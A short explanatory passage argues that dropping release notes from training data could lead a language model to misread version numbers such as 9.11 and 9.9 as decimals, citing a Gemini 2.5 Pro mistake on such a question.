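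Removing release notes could also cause the opposite error, in which a model reads version numbers as decimals. To recognise 9.11 as a version number, a model must have seen version numbers and the words that usually surround them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had presumably seen plenty and still got Zhu Liang's version question wrong. A model trained without release notes would have even less basis for putting version 9.11 after version 9.9.
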